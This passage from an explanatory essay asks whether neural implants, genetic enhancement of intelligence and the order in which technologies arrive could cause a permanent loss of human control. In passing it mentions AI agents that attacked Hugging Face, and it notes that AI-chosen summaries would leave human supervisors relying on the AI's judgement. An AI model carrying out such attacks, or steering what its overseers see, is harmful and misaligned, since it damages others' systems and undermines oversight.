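| Gene drives | Yes, within a species that reproduces sexually | Perhaps, with a working reversal method |

### Destruction or emergency rule

Like mechanical replicators, these organisms would not govern people. People could still decide how to respond for as long as their institutions survived, even if no response could remove the organism.

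Institutions can survive enormous loss of life. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in about five years, yet kingdoms and courts continued. A mirror bacterium that killed crops and livestock as well as people might do more lasting damage, because it would still be present as survivors tried to rebuild. If they could not rebuild, mass death would have caused an irreversible loss of control, and in the worst case humans would go extinct.

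People could also lose control to their own government. An epidemic gives rulers good reasons to restrict movement, ban gatherings and track people, and some rulers keep such powers. Egypt's government declared a state of emergency after President Sadat's assassination in 1981 and renewed it for three decades. Mass protests brought down his successor in 2011, and the emergency lapsed the following year, so even long emergency rule can end.

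Emergency rule might be harder to end if the organism never went away. The government could always point to a real danger, and people might depend on the state for filtered air, safe food and scarce drugs. But the damage would have to fall within a fairly narrow range, severe enough to justify permanent restrictions but mild enough that the state could still enforce them.

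## Neural implants

Neural implants are devices in or on the brain that record or stimulate neurons. People whose government kept emergency powers for decades could still privately want those powers to end, but if a state could use implants to find out what people think, or to alter what they want, there might be nobody left who wished to regain control. Existing implants are a long way from doing either. They let a few paralysed people operate computers, and they relieve the symptoms of several brain diseases.

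### What implants do in 2026

When a person tries to move a hand, neurons in the brain's movement areas fire in a recognisable pattern, even if an injured spinal cord no longer carries the signal to the muscles. A recording implant picks up this activity, and software learns which patterns go with which movements. The person can then move a cursor or robotic arm by trying to move.

Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk, first implanted a patient in January 2024. Its device has 1,024 electrodes. In one operation lasting nearly five hours, a robot placed them about 4 millimetres deep in the brain area that controls the hand, according to Infostart's *Csodát tett Elon Musk agychipje a lebénult sportolónál* (2026). By January 2026, 21 people in four countries had the implant. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which relays the company's figures, reports that several of them have reached 8 to 10 bits a second,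 the average range for able-bodied people using a mouse. (A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.) Some have typed up to 40 words a minute.

In Neuralink's first patient, 85% of the threads that carry the electrodes shifted, and the system needed constant recalibration, according to 24 Канал's *Рік з чипом у мозку*. Neuralink reports better signals in 18 of its next 20 patients and no serious harm from the device, but no regulator has approved the implant.

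Neuralink is also trying to restore speech. In November, CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reported that one participant had phoned his wife in a synthetic voice and given commands to Grok, an AI agent. Neuralink tested these features with only one person and has not published detailed accuracy figures.

China has moved faster towards routine use. Its regulator approved NEO, an implant from Neuracle Technology, in March 2026, and a patient in Shanghai received the first commercial one on July 13, as Liu (2026) reports in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*. NEO sits outside the brain's tough outer membrane and lets people with certain spinal injuries close an air-powered glove. Every trial participant's grip improved to some degree, according to People's Daily Online's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer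 interface for medical use*. But NEO has fewer channels than Neuralink's device and sits further from the neurons. It has been tested on 36 patients, and the approval covers only people who can still partly use their upper arms, according to Business Standard's *China approves first brain-computer interface product for commercial use*.

Two Shanghai companies have more ambitious designs. StairMed planned to implant 40 more patients in 2026. NeuroXess's implant, which goes beneath the membrane, entered a fast-track review in July, according to Qi (2026), in *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*.

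Stimulating implants are older and much more common. Cochlear implants restore hearing, and well over 100,000 people have had deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes send pulses into the brain, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease.

### Reading speech and reading beliefs

Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how Neuralink trained its speech implant to decode speech from the brain signals of Kenneth Shock, who has the paralysing disease ALS. The implant records from brain areas that control the muscles of the mouth, tongue and vocal cords. Shock spoke sentences aloud, then mouthed them, then only imagined saying them, while software matched his brain signals to speech sounds. Training therefore required his cooperation, and the decoder detects what he is trying to say, whether or not he believes it.

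With other systems, researchers have gone somewhat further and reconstructed meaning from language that people heard or only imagined (Jiang 2026, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*). A more powerful implant might pick up a word someone considered and rejected, or an emotion they chose not to show. But neither is a belief, and people who oppose the government spend most of the day thinking about other things, so an interrogator would have to prompt them and interpret the reaction. Anger at a picture of the president might come from opposition to him or annoyance at the test.

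In the *Journal of Futures Studies*, Rafferty (2021) predicts that implants will let dictators detect dissent "without fail". That would be hard to achieve. Suppose 1% of a million people are dissidents, and a test is right 90% of the time about both dissidents and loyal citizens. It would catch 9,000 of the 10,000 dissidents but also accuse 99,000 loyal people, so only one in 12 of the accused would be a dissident. A ruthless government might punish all the accused anyway, but that would give loyal people a reason to turn against it.

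### Treating symptoms and changing motives

Deep brain stimulation delivers pulses to a whole region of the brain, which can stop a tremor or weaken an obsession. It cannot insert a particular belief, because nobody knows which neurons would have to change, but it can affect decisions more crudely. Some Parkinson's patients have become impulsive or manic after treatment, and Rafferty lists accidental personality changes among the known risks.

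Rafferty also cites experiments in which stimulation taught mice to seek or avoid something. The researchers had genetically altered the mice's neurons to respond to light, so the results are weak evidence of what a state could do to people with today's implants. Causing pain or fear would be easier than creating loyalty, but a government could punish disloyal thoughts automatically only if it could detect them.

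The most worrying devices would both record and stimulate brain activity. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) expects reading from and writing to the brain to become one of AI's most transformative uses within a decade. Some of these systems would adjust their own stimulation for patients whom other treatments have failed. An implant for political control would need to adjust its stimulation in a similar way to produce loyalty, which is a far harder target than a tremor because a sensor can measure a tremor directly.

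### Implants and permanent dictatorship

Rafferty calls implants a risk factor, meaning that they make another catastrophe, permanent totalitarianism, more likely. Caplan had mentioned that brain scanning could help dictators, but Rafferty thinks brain stimulation is the greater danger because it could prevent dissent from forming. If implants guaranteed loyalty, a totalitarian state would no longer need to shield its people from the example of freer countries, and nuclear weapons could deter invasion. A single country could then stay totalitarian forever without conquering the world.

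Rafferty adds that democracies would still occasionally collapse, and none could recover once its new rulers had implanted the population, so every country would eventually become a dictatorship.

Some invented figures show how much this depends on dictatorships never ending. Suppose that in each century a fifth of free countries become dictatorships and half of dictatorships become free. In the long run, about 71% of countries will be free. If implants cut the share of dictatorships that become free each century from half to 5%, the long-run share of free countries falls to 20%. It falls to zero only if dictatorships never become free. Even then, if every country started free, about a tenth would still be free after 1,000 years.

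Recovery would probably be possible. Somebody has to operate the implants, and a ruler who implanted the operators would need other people to operate theirs. Implants also fail and need maintenance, and a new ruler might switch them off.

Controlling a population this way would require a device that could recognise attitudes, change motives selectively and work for decades in almost anyone. No such device exists. If one did, 1,000 surgical robots working day and night would need more than 28 years to implant it in 50 million adults at five hours per operation, or just under three years at half an hour per operation.

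But a ruler might need to implant only the 10,000 or so generals, officials and possible successors who could threaten the regime. Ten robots could do that in about seven months, even at five hours per operation. This is the most plausible version of Rafferty's scenario, since it would help with Caplan's problem of succession and the ruler could make an implant a condition of promotion. It still requires a way to change motives reliably. By the time one exists, AI may have automated the army and the ministries, and the loyalty of officials may matter much less.

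### Hacked implants

Attackers could break into the software that connects an implant to a computer without understanding the brain. They could then steal data or send false commands to whatever the implant controls, such as a robotic arm or an AI agent. If the implant stimulates the brain, they could also stop the treatment or cause distress. Other medical devices have had similar weaknesses. In 2017 American regulators approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers that an attacker could in principle have reprogrammed, though they knew of no patients harmed this way.

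Such attacks would be terrible crimes against individuals. To threaten a whole society's control, attackers would need to compromise the implants of many powerful people at once, and hardly any powerful people have them. The victims' colleagues could also disable the devices. AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might become good at finding flaws in implants, but they would have easier ways to disrupt a government.

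The same weaknesses could help people under a dictatorship that controls them through implants. Rafferty suggests that outsiders might free them with a cyberattack or an electromagnetic pulse, which disables electronics. Shielding the implants against a pulse would also block the signals they need to communicate.

### Would merging with AI keep people in control?

Some technologists see implants as a defence against AI. Jiang notes that Neuralink hopes to achieve "symbiosis" between people and AI. According to *The Rise of Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI)*, the AI entrepreneur Trent McConaghy argues that people need such interfaces to compete with superintelligent systems that turn against them.

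Bostrom thinks implants are unlikely to produce superintelligence, for reasons summarised in *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*. Implants carry substantial health risks, and they would have to compete with eyes, ears and hands, which already move information in and out of the brain well. Even if implants moved it faster, the brain would probably be too slow in other ways to benefit. People also could not download knowledge from one another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Jiang similarly argues that copying a pianist's brain activity into another brain would not transfer the skill, because the activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes.

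Measurements of human behaviour support Bostrom's doubt about bandwidth. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the senses gather about a billion bits a second, while human behaviour conveys only about 10. The sensory figure comes mainly from the eye, where each of about 6 million light-sensitive cones produces around 270 bits a second, as *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains. The behavioural figure is an average over activities such as speaking, typing and solving a Rubik's cube. A fast typist enters about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because the rest of the text makes it easy to guess.

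The exact limit is debatable. Angle puts it at less than 50 bits a second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He runs Paradromics, an implant maker, so he has no commercial reason to understate what people could gain from implants. Jiang accepts that thoughts might be faster inside the brain than anyone can express them, but doubts they are much faster, since conscious choices depend on attention and working memory.

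Both figures are tiny compared with the output of AI. At 10 bits a second, a person could follow about 144,000 tokens in a 16-hour day, assuming four characters to a token. Reading the ten trillion or so tokens that OpenAI can generate each day would take about 70 million people, or 14 million at 50 bits a second. Supervisors could read a small selection instead, but if AI chose it, they would be relying on the AI's judgement.

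More electrodes would help people who cannot move or speak, and might make their implants more accurate. They would do much less for healthy people. Neuralink's best users already control a cursor about as fast as other people do with a mouse. Meister told Scientific American that even with a brain implant, Musk could communicate with a computer no faster than by telephone.

A better argument for merging is that an implant could give an AI system information its user had not consciously expressed. If the implant detected alarm at a proposed action, the system could stop before the user finished objecting. This might make a cooperative assistant safer. However, Jiang warns that a brain signal is not a decision until the person recognises and confirms it, and confirmation takes time. The implant would also not restrain AI systems that were not connected to anybody.

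Merging with AI could even weaken people's control by making them depend on it for judgement. Writing a ten-word reply takes about 50 bits, or five seconds at Zheng and Meister's rate, while approving one the AI suggests may take a single bit. Someone who approved suggestions all day might slowly stop forming their own opinions. The Grok prototype shows that the basic connection already works, but people can become just as dependent through a phone. An implant would add a new danger only if it could make the AI's advice feel right, and no existing device does that.

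### How soon implants could reach a million neurons

Nobody knows how many neurons an implant would have to record to recognise political attitudes. A million seems a modest guess, since that is only one in every 86,000 in the brain. Schons gives about 1,000 as the usual limit for today's implanted electrodes, so reaching a million would take ten doublings:

1,000 × 2^10 ≈ 1 million

Stevenson and Kording's *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011) found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) puts their estimate at 7.4 years and reports that Stevenson later revised it to six. The last row of the table shows how fast progress would have to be to reach a million neurons recorded at once by 2050.

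| Doubling time | Time for ten doublings | Year reached, starting in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | 74 years | 2100 |
| 6 years | 60 years | 2086 |
| 2.4 years | 24 years | 2050 |

The trend is based on research recordings, many of them in animals, and devices for patients may come later. Electrodes also damage the tissue they pass through, which makes it hard to keep adding more. Optical recording already reaches a million neurons, but it requires genetically altered cells and direct access to the brain.

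A well-funded company might progress faster than the trend, and better software might extract more information from fewer neurons. But political control would require stimulating neurons precisely as well as recording them. Implants that could reliably change people's loyalties are therefore unlikely before the second half of the century, unless AI greatly speeds up neuroscience.

### Demand and law

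Few healthy people would accept brain surgery for an implant that worked no faster than a mouse. Devices worn outside the head avoid surgery but perform much worse. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, users of one such device achieved less than 0.5 bits a second, compared with about 5 or 6 with a mouse.

Slow devices might still suffice for crude monitoring. Rafferty cites an experiment in which a consumer headset detected that people had seen a face before, even when they did not remember it. ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (2026) reports that industry observers expect the technology to spread from medicine to factories, schools and everyday life. If employers or schools required it, using it would no longer be entirely voluntary.

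Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the data drawn from it, and Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Such laws can stop a company from selling brain recordings, but they offer less protection against a government that wants them. Rafferty notes that many countries have dropped inconvenient protections during a crisis. He also thinks it would be hard to keep the technology from dictators, because implants need no rare materials and anyone could take apart a consumer product to learn how it works.

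A ban on requiring implants for a job, especially in the army or the civil service, would address the more plausible danger, which is that a ruler would try to implant only the elite. A ruler could repeal the ban, but officials and soldiers would then have warning while they could still refuse the implants.

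## Genetic enhancement of intelligence

Genetic enhancement would make people more intelligent by choosing or changing the DNA they start life with. Unlike a neural implant, it would not enhance anyone already alive, but people born with the advantage could pass it on to their children. Parents can already buy the weakest version, which ranks embryos by predicted intelligence. Stronger versions would edit an embryo's genes, or breed several generations of embryos in a laboratory before producing a child. People could lose control if an enhanced group, or a government that sponsored one, used the advantage to keep power from everyone else.

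### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and place one or more of the embryos in the womb. Before that, a laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. A polygenic score adds up their estimated effects to predict how intelligent the child will be, and parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

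The average advantage over an embryo picked at random is:

expected gain = M × S × a

M is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), where n is the number of embryos. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. S is the spread, or standard deviation, of the IQ differences that genes cause among embryos of the same parents. The score's accuracy, a, is its correlation with those differences and runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

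Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, used a standard deviation of 7.5 points for genetic differences in IQ among embryos of the same parents. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population. If genes account for half of the variance, and such embryos have half as much genetic variance as the population, the standard deviation among them is √(15² × ½ × ½) = 7.5. The best of ten embryos is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above their average, so selecting it with a perfect genetic score would gain 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports the same figure from the paper's table.

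Real scores are much less accurate. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ among unrelated people. Its accuracy in the formula is the square root of the ratio of that share to the share that genes explain, or √(0.043 / 0.5) = 0.29. This gives a gain of 3.4 points from ten embryos. The paper's simulations gave about 3.

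Even that may be too high, because a score trained on unrelated people partly reflects their circumstances. A variant that is common in a prosperous region, for example, may be associated with high test results without causing them. That association helps predict which of two strangers will do better, but not which of two embryos from the same parents, because they would grow up in the same home. Lin, Procopio and colleagues compared siblings and found that about half of the scores' predictive power came from differences between families, according to a summary of *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*.

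The highest recent figure comes from Nucleus Genomics, an American company that tested its 2026 score on about 40,000 siblings. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the score accounts for about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings, after adjusting for the unreliability of the siblings' test. The table applies the formula to these results, keeping the spread at 7.5 points.

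| Score | Accuracy | Gain from best of five | Gain from best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, as in Shulman and Bostrom's case | 1.00 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Karavani and colleagues' score | 0.29 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| The same score, if half of the variance it explains disappears within families | 0.21 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Nucleus's score, on the company's figures | 0.62 | 5.4 | 7.1 |

The gap between 7.1 and 11.5 points exists because nobody knows the effects of every variant, and rare ones are especially hard to measure. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculates that selecting from ten embryos would gain about 9 points even with a perfect score based only on common variants. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev puts the upper limit at only 6.

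Nucleus therefore claims slightly more than Gusev thinks possible, perhaps because it adjusts for an unreliable test. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, since genes affect a person's ability and not their luck on one short test, but the result depends on how unreliable the test is. Until independent researchers confirm the company's figure, a gain of 3 to 7 points from ten embryos seems a fair range.

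A typical IVF cycle yields only about five usable embryos, and producing more has diminishing returns. Going from ten embryos to a thousand would roughly double the gain.

The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues worked through a case in which selection raised the expected IQ from 100 to 106. Even if the score and the parents' IQs together captured every genetic influence, the child's IQ would have a 95% chance of falling between 88 and 125, and about a one-in-four chance of being below average.

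### What companies sell

Nucleus advertises a difference of 14 IQ points, which is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Without the test, parents would get an average embryo, so the benefit is half as large. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that Nucleus also screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts height and eye colour. A competitor, Herasight, screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ, according to Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*.

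In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the most intelligent embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. Data from Karavani and colleagues suggest that the watchdog was right. They studied 28 large families with adult children, and in most of them the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest, even though such scores predict height much better than they predict IQ.

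The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. Polygenic scores work less well for people without European ancestry, because researchers have mostly trained them on data from Europeans. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* argues for regulation on these grounds and warns of a society divided into genetic haves and have-nots.

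### Editing embryos

Embryo selection can only choose among the gene combinations that two parents produce, while editing could add variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had made babies from embryos edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He went to prison for three years. Making babies from edited embryos is illegal in the United States (NPR, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026), Britain and many other countries.

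Companies are nevertheless preparing for a change in the law. Origin Genomics, which launched in New York in March 2026, is studying how to correct severe inherited diseases in donated embryos and describes its work as research only. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised $30 million from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, which relays British and American reports, adds that Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules are looser. Preventive's founder says the company has no current plans to implant embryos.

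Neither company proposes to edit embryos for intelligence, but others are openly interested in doing so. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley, California, where participants discussed engineering smarter and stronger children. The physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded an embryo-testing company, predicted there that future historians would highlight the meeting as a moment when humans took control of their own evolution.

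Editing for intelligence would be much harder than correcting a disease caused by one mutation. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, it would take 35 successful edits in the same embryo to match the 7 points that Nucleus claims for selection. Researchers would also need to know exactly which variants to change. A score can rely on a marker that people usually inherit along with the variant that affects intelligence, but editing the marker would do nothing.

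Each edit also brings risks. The tool may cut DNA in the wrong place or change only some of the embryo's cells (mosaicism). Origin Genomics is still working on both problems for single mutations, so making dozens of safe edits at once seems a long way off.

### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

A third method, which Shulman and Bostrom call iterated embryo selection, would repeat selection over several generations in the laboratory. Researchers would choose the embryos with the best scores, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos for the next round. Each round might take six months or less, compared with about 25 years for a normal human generation.

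This already partly works in mice. In 2016 the Japanese biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy pups that later had pups of their own. In June 2026 the Californian company Conception announced that it had made early human egg cells from stem cells. These eggs are not yet mature, as Conception acknowledges in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026). Its chief executive said the company still had a lot of work to do before considering clinical trials, as Raj (2026) reports in *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells*.

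Scientists in Oregon took a different route in 2025, putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs, making those eggs discard half of their chromosomes, and fertilising them. Superinteressante's *Cientistas criam óvulos fecundáveis a partir de células da pele humana* reports that they made 82 eggs. About 9% grew into embryos old enough for IVF, all with chromosome errors. The team thought it would take at least ten years before patients could use the method. It needs one donated egg for every egg it produces, so it would be poorly suited to making large numbers of embryos. Laboratory-made human sperm is not ready either, and *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) discusses the remaining scientific and safety problems.

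If usable human eggs and sperm became available, repeated selection could produce very large gains. The next table assumes that each round adds 7 points, roughly what Nucleus claims for the best of ten embryos. To avoid inbreeding, the embryos in each cross must come from unrelated families, so each extra round doubles the number of egg and sperm donors needed at the start.

| Rounds of selection | Total gain in IQ points | Original donors | Average share of the child's DNA from each donor |
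|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 21 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 35 | 32 | 1/32 |

Five rounds would take about two years. The real gain would probably be smaller, because each round uses up some of the useful variation, and a score becomes less reliable for embryos unlike anyone in the data used to build it. Cells may also pick up mutations during so long in the laboratory. Many parents would not want a child with only a thirty-second of their DNA, which might limit demand more than the technical difficulties do, though a government running a breeding programme would care less about that.

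### A hereditary elite

Suppose only the richest 1% of parents in a country use these methods. For simplicity, assume that their children would otherwise have average intelligence and that IQ varies as much within each group as it does now. After one round of selection, worth 7 points, these children would make up about 4% of all children with an IQ above 145. After five rounds, worth 35 points, they would make up about two-thirds.

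In the second case, the country's scientists, judges and senior officials might increasingly come from a small class of families. Those families could use their influence to keep the technology expensive or reserve it for themselves. Their children would have wealth and connections as well as a genetic advantage, and could afford the best methods for their own children.

But high intelligence does not by itself give anyone control over society. The other 99% would still have nearly all the votes, and could ban the technology, tax its users or make it free for everyone. Enhanced people would also disagree among themselves, as clever people do now. Aristocracies have ruled for centuries through law, property and force, without any genetic advantage, so a permanent elite is more likely to arise from those than from genetic enhancement.

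The genetic advantage would also shrink if enhanced people married unenhanced people. Someone with a 35-point advantage and an unenhanced partner would pass on about 17 points to their child, and about 9 to a grandchild if that child also had an unenhanced partner. To stay distinct, the elite would have to marry each other or use the technology again in every generation. Both are possible, but the rest of society would have many decades to stop them.

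Parents might also lose the freedom to refuse enhancement. The philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued that parents are obliged to select the best children they can. In *A not so new eugenics*, another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, replies that this reasoning is hard to reconcile with letting people decide for themselves, and brings the new eugenics close to the old. If parents have a duty to have enhanced children because society benefits, it is hard to explain why the state should not enforce that duty.

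### Rival states and faster science

Governments might sponsor enhancement because they feared that a rival would do it first. However, the race would be slow. A government that began a programme in 2040 would get its first adult scientists after 2060, and a rival that copied it five years later would be only five years behind. Few elected leaders would spend much on a programme whose benefits would come long after they had left office.

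A dictator who expected his regime to last might be more patient, and might select for obedience instead of intelligence. Like the loyalty implants that Rafferty fears, this could help a regime survive its founder's death. Selection would be less precise than implants, since a score could only shift average obedience and many children would still turn out rebellious. The ruler would also have to survive the two decades before the first selected children grew up.

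Enhanced people might also invent dangerous technology, such as nanofactories or engineered pathogens, sooner than anyone else would have. Shulman and Bostrom describe human ability as a major input to scientific progress. In the example above, one round of selection would increase the number of children with an IQ above 145 by only about 3%, which would hardly change the pace of science, but five rounds would nearly triple the number of such children. Enhanced people might be better at foreseeing the dangers, including those of AI, so it is unclear whether the overall risk would rise or fall.

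### Twenty years to change course

Genetic enhancement gives people more time to respond than most of the other technologies do. An embryo chosen at the end of 2026 will not become an adult until 2045 and is unlikely to hold much power before the 2060s. Repeated embryo selection would speed up the breeding, but the children would still have to grow up. If laboratories could use it to produce children by 2040, which would be fast, those children would reach adulthood around 2060.

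During those years, doctors could find out whether the children were healthy, and schools could see whether they were unusually able. If something went wrong, governments could stop the practice before any enhanced person held office. An AI takeover or a release of mirror bacteria might not allow this kind of trial and error. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have a significant but probably not drastic effect over 50 years, with larger effects accumulating over several generations.

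The delay helps only if governments act on what they observe. In the example above, 40,000 enhanced children would be born every year, so there would be 800,000 by the time the oldest turned 20. Many would have influential parents, and they would soon be voting themselves. As with Collingridge's car, the practice could gain defenders before its harms were clear.

Embryo selection would be fairly simple to end, since it adds no new genes. Edits are harder to undo because a person with an edit in one copy of a gene passes it to half of their children on average. Doctors could help people who wanted to avoid this by choosing embryos without the edit, but forcing people to do so, or to have no children, would be a grave abuse. A harmful edit might therefore persist for generations. That would be an irreversible mistake, but people could make it without necessarily losing control of their society.

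### What would make the danger severe

The six questions show why genetic enhancement looks less dangerous than most of the alternatives.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is it physically possible? | Yes for selection, and probably for the stronger methods |
| When could it arrive? | Weak selection is already on sale, but adults produced by repeated selection are unlikely before about 2060 |
| Does it pursue goals of its own? | The technology does not, though enhanced people would have goals like anyone else |
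| Can it copy itself or spread? | Only when people have children |
| Does it act faster than people can respond? | No |
| Can people withdraw it afterwards? | They can stop using it, but cannot easily remove inherited edits or an entrenched elite |

Genetic enhancement could cause a permanent loss of control only if several unlikely conditions held at once. Repeated selection would have to work in humans about as well as calculated. One group or state would have to keep the technique to itself for at least a generation and remain united. It would also need a way to rule without everyone else's cooperation, which high intelligence alone would not provide. Automated armies and ministries could make this possible, but whoever controlled them would already have most of what an enhanced elite could offer.

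Exclusive access is probably the hardest of these conditions to meet. Reading DNA is cheap, the research is international, and companies are developing laboratory-made eggs that they hope to sell to as many infertile couples as possible. A government could try to run a secret programme, but it would have to hide thousands of exceptionally bright children for 20 years.

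## Which technology comes first, and how each affects the others

The danger a technology poses and the date it arrives both depend partly on which other technologies have already arrived. Nanofactories, for example, would pose a different danger in a state that had already automated its army. More than half of the probability Snodin gave to molecular nanotechnology arriving by 2040 comes from scenarios in which AI transforms the world first, and a ranking that treated the two technologies separately would leave this out.

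Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes several ways one technology can affect another. Telescopes weren't possible until clear glass was available, and petroleum products made whale oil unnecessary. Similarly, human emulation requires better microscopes and cheaper computing, and AI may make emulated workers unnecessary before anyone produces one.

### Differential technological development

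In 2002 Bostrom proposed trying to delay dangerous technologies and hasten beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies, a strategy he called differential technological development. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from ever being developed. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do only a little harm, but a single violation of a ban on destructive replicators could be fatal. Governments have more influence over the pace of development, and perhaps the order, than over whether a technology is ever developed. Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnological weapons to be in place before many states could make such weapons, and vaccines and sensors to stay ahead of new biological weapons.

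Sandberg uses imagined histories to show why the order of technologies matters. Long sea voyages didn't have to come before vaccines, and if vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, people might have settled beyond the Earth by the time a nuclear war could threaten them with extinction.

He also reviewed past attempts to restrict technology and found that none worked completely. Bans worked best when a technology needed large, visible facilities rather than cheap, small laboratories, when few people wanted it, or when one authority rather than many regulators could decide and enforce. By these standards, mirror bacteria are a good candidate for a ban today, because hardly anyone wants them. AI is a mixed case because its largest data centres are easy to find, but demand is enormous and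 the developers work under rival governments.

Delay can be useful even if it is temporary. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical analysis, argues that expanding a technology slowly gives people time to learn whether it is harmful and to build safeguards before it reaches a scale at which the harm is more difficult to reduce. This partly answers Collingridge's dilemma, because slower expansion lengthens the period in which people know something about the effects and can still act on them.

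Hastening protective technologies, the other half of Bostrom's proposal, is also difficult. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expresses doubt that defences alone can be enough, because they would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. Companies also build what sells, whether or not it protects anyone. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, regards aligning markets and other institutions with the principle as a central problem. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, suggest that governments and philanthropists could use the principle when deciding which research to fund.

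Some technologies protect people from extinction but make a permanent loss of control more likely. Bostrom recommended pursuing surveillance vigorously because it could help enforce rules on dangerous technologies, but the permanent dictatorships he feared would also depend on it. Keeping people in control of their society therefore depends partly on who runs a protective technology and whether anyone can remove them.

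### Emulation before AI

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the case for developing whole-brain emulation before advanced AI: emulations would inherit human values, people understand human minds better than they would understand a new kind of machine, and the change might be slower.

None of these advantages is certain. Human values have not prevented people from becoming tyrants, and copying someone's values may take a more faithful emulation than copying their ability to work. Nobody knows how an emulation would behave after being modified to be more intelligent. The change might not be slower either, since the number of emulations could grow as fast as their owners could buy computers.

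Bostrom's main worry was that research on brain emulation would first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. In an article for The Conversation, he wrote that this would probably happen. He thought it undesirable because programmers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. Learning is difficult to emulate, so researchers who could not measure how neurons learn might instead use machine learning to train that part of the model until it performed well. The result might be very capable but no longer have reliably human motives.

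Even faithful emulations would not remove the danger from AI, because they could build AI themselves. Humanity would then go through two risky transitions instead of one. The second might be easier to manage, since fast and numerous emulations would be closer to the new AI in ability than ordinary people are. According to the guide, emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, but the combined effect is unclear.

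There is somewhat less reason to worry about brain-like AI than when Bostrom raised the concern, because companies have built powerful AI without detailed knowledge of the brain. But their success also makes brain emulation unlikely to come first. No laboratory has faithfully emulated even a worm, while AI already does much of the work of developing its successors.

### Enhanced people before AI

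Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that the most attractive path might be to enhance people first, through genetic engineering and better institutions. He accepted that smarter people would make faster progress in computer science and bring superintelligence sooner, but he thought its earlier arrival would be acceptable if more competent people then designed and supervised it.

Genetic enhancement is too slow to help people control AGI. Adults produced by repeated embryo selection are unlikely before about 2060, and they would still need years of training and experience. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's relatively cautious experts expect AGI sooner than that, if it arrives this century. Greater intelligence might also do little to make people cautious, because enhanced researchers at competing companies would face the same pressure to hurry as researchers do now.

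A government can strengthen its institutions within a few years, without waiting for a new generation, by training inspectors or giving courts technical staff. This would improve supervision of AI whether or not anyone is ever enhanced.

### AI before nanotechnology

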